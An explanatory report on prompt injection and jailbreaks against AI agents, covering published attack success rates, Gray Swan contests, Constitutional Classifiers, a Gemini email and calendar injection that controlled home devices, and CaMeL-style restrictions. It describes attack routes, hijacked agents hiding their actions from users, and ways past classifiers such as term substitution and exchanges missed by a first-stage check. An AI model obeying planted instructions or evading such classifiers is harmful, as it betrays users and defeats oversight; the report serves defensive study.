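The models can't be ranked from the table because the attackers differ so much. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which appears in both tests, shows the difference. Its rate was 9.2 per cent after 15 ready-made attacks. When Gemini 4 Argon's agents adapted their attacks to this model, they succeeded in 69 per cent of scenarios after 150 attempts and 94 per cent after 320. Some of the gap comes from the larger number of attempts and from the planted tasks in Kurakin and colleagues' test, which were harmless and so less likely to be refused. Even so, the 9.2 per cent doesn't show the most an attacker could achieve.

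Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also tests its models on coding and screen control against attackers who revise their attacks on the test scenarios over many attempts. It calls this threat model deliberately permissive, and reports that Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in each of its injection tests. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so even the September figures now describe an older model.

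### When the test gets new attacks

A model's score can also change without any change to the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported Anthropic's earlier results for Opus 5. No attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on Gray Swan's test the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for Fable 5.

The September card gives 4.8 per cent for Opus 5 and 6.5 per cent for Fable 5, both more than double the earlier rates. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks from Gray Swan's contests to the results it reports. It had also changed the set-up so that flagged conversations went to the older model, but it found no sign that this made the models easier to hijack, so the new scenarios and attacks are the more likely reason for the increase. As a rough illustration, if Opus 5's rate on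 the 28 older scenarios was still 2.0 per cent and all 37 scenarios counted equally, its rate on the nine new ones would average about 13.5 per cent.

The new attacks could have this effect without being a new kind of attack, since contest participants may have found versions of old tricks that work better on recent models. Either way, the 2.0 per cent figure was fair for the attacks in the earlier collection but too low for those that people wrote next.

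Contest participants tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models tend to do worse on a test built from the resulting attacks than models the participants never saw. Anthropic therefore excludes from its comparison every model that was a target in the contests. This makes the comparison fairer, but all the remaining models face attacks designed for other models.

### Classifiers trained on synthetic jailbreaks

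Anthropic defends against jailbreaks partly with separate classifiers that read the conversation and block harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. The developer writes a "constitution" that lists which kinds of content are harmful and which are allowed. Language models use the list to generate training examples, and software rewrites these in many forms. The training also includes many harmless conversations, to limit over-refusal. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the list and generate new examples without waiting for people to collect real attacks.

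One classifier checks what the user writes. Another checks the model's answer as the model produces it and can stop a harmful one partway through. The two support each other, because a user trying to get past the output classifier usually has to ask for a disguised answer, and the input classifier can learn to recognise such requests.

Anthropic mainly aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. These are especially useful to an attacker who needs help with many steps of a dangerous project. Hired and volunteer red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a revised version that raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points but needed 23.7 per cent more computation.

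In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration protected by the classifiers. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Within about a week, four people had answers to all eight, and one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The earlier red-teamers had attacked a different version with different questions, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether the classifiers became stronger or weaker. The results do show that new attackers can succeed quickly even after others have searched for a long time and failed.

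*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the next version, revised partly in response to attacks on the first. The old output classifier read the answer without the question, so an attacker could ask the model to replace dangerous terms with innocent ones and the answer would look harmless. The new "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, so it can recognise the substitution.

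Reading whole conversations takes more computation, so the new system works in two stages. A lightweight check looks at everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computation. The system also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read internal activations the model has already computed. This design uses about a fortieth of the computation the exchange classifier would need to read everything, and it refuses about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack produced answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

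The system improved substantially, using much less compute and refusing very little. The result still covers only one attacker goal, getting answers to all eight questions, and an attacker who needs only one answer has an easier task. Using two stages also creates a new weakness, because a harmful exchange that the lightweight first check misses never reaches the better classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests using automated red-teaming to produce better training data, which would bring the method closer to the adversarial training loop.

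### Attacks by outsiders

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a contest run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. The contest was not entirely independent, because government institutes and developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, helped to design it, but the companies did not write the attacks.

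The participants had to both make the agent carry out the attacker's task and keep the user from noticing. An agent that leaks a file and then mentions it in its reply gives the user a chance to respond. Since participants managed both with every model, developers can't rely on users to report successful attacks.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked Gemini assistants that people were already using. They sent a target an email or calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the target later asked the assistant about their messages or events, it read the instructions and acted on them. This let the researchers switch on appliances in the target's home, record the target through Zoom, or find their location through a web browser. After the researchers reported the attacks, Google added specific protections, and the researchers then lowered their estimate of the risk to between very low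 and medium.

The researchers planted text through email and calendar invitations, the same two routes Shi and colleagues used in their tests of Gemini. The consequences were less familiar, because the researchers used the assistant's connections to other applications to reach physical devices. A developer who judges injections mainly by whether private text leaks could miss this danger, even if the planted text resembles the training attacks. OpenAI's fake-reasoning attack, by contrast, got past GPT-5.1 because of the form of its text.

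Google now searches continuously for new attack routes, through its own and outside programmes, and catalogues them. Outsiders therefore supply some of the material for later defences.

### What the records leave out

Each published rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeeded in a test. Nobody knows the number of attempts or successes in real use, because a failed injection may sit unnoticed in an inbox and a successful one may look like something the user asked for. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages apply to its test environments and are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

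The harm an attack can do depends as much on the number of targets as on its success rate. Anthropic observes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that reads it and obeys. If a typical attack on Fable 5.1 worked 0.07 per cent of the time in real use, as it did in Gray Swan's test, an attacker who reached a million such agents would hijack about 700 of them. A real attacker would raise that number by sending the best attack available, but Anthropic's products have further protections that this test left out, which would lower it.

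It is also hard to establish that no attack has succeeded. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of them and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It then reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had got around its safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. Anthropic may well be right on both points, but it decided what counted as dangerous, and a review can find only what its methods can recognise. A jailbreak that disguises harmful text well enough to pass a classifier might also pass a review based on similar methods.

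Developers also choose what to publish, and when. OpenAI announced the December update without a success rate but gave rates for later models. Anthropic reports results by type of environment and number of attempts, which makes weak points such as screen control easier to see. A developer that publishes less may appear safer because readers see fewer of its failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for a newer model, warns in discussing its alignment tests that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to injection.

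### Restricting what an agent can do

All these defences need the model or a classifier to recognise an attack, or at least to ignore it. A developer can instead limit the harm an agent can do after an attack fools it.

Several products already do this to some extent. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* lists software that removes suspicious links, which an attacker could use to steal private data, and a system that asks the user to confirm certain actions. OpenAI advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of their accounts when it doesn't need access. An agent that isn't logged in to the user's email can't send a resignation letter from it, however convincing the injection is.

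Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, uses probes to inspect incoming data for injections and a classifier that can block dangerous actions. Anthropic notes that an attack must defeat both layers. How much this helps depends on whether the same attacks defeat both. If each layer misses one attack in ten, one in a hundred gets through when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten gets through when both miss the same attacks.

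*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second extracts the information the program needs from emails, web pages and other untrusted data, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks fixed rules before every action.

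Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Anna's last email. The first model writes a program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the report. If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the agent doesn't delete them, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the email can't add one. An attacker could still try to change the address. The software records that the address came from untrusted data, so a rule can require the user to approve it or allow only addresses already in the user's contacts.

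Unlike training against known attacks, this protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection. It works only if the rules are right, and it covers only actions. An injection could still make the second model write a false summary of an email, which the user might believe.

The restrictions also make the agent less useful. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. The restrictions limit the agent most when it can't know the steps in advance. For example, an agent that never takes instructions from data can't carry out the request "do whatever Anna asks in her email". The developer can ask the user to approve each step, but a user who has to approve dozens of harmless steps may stop reading them.
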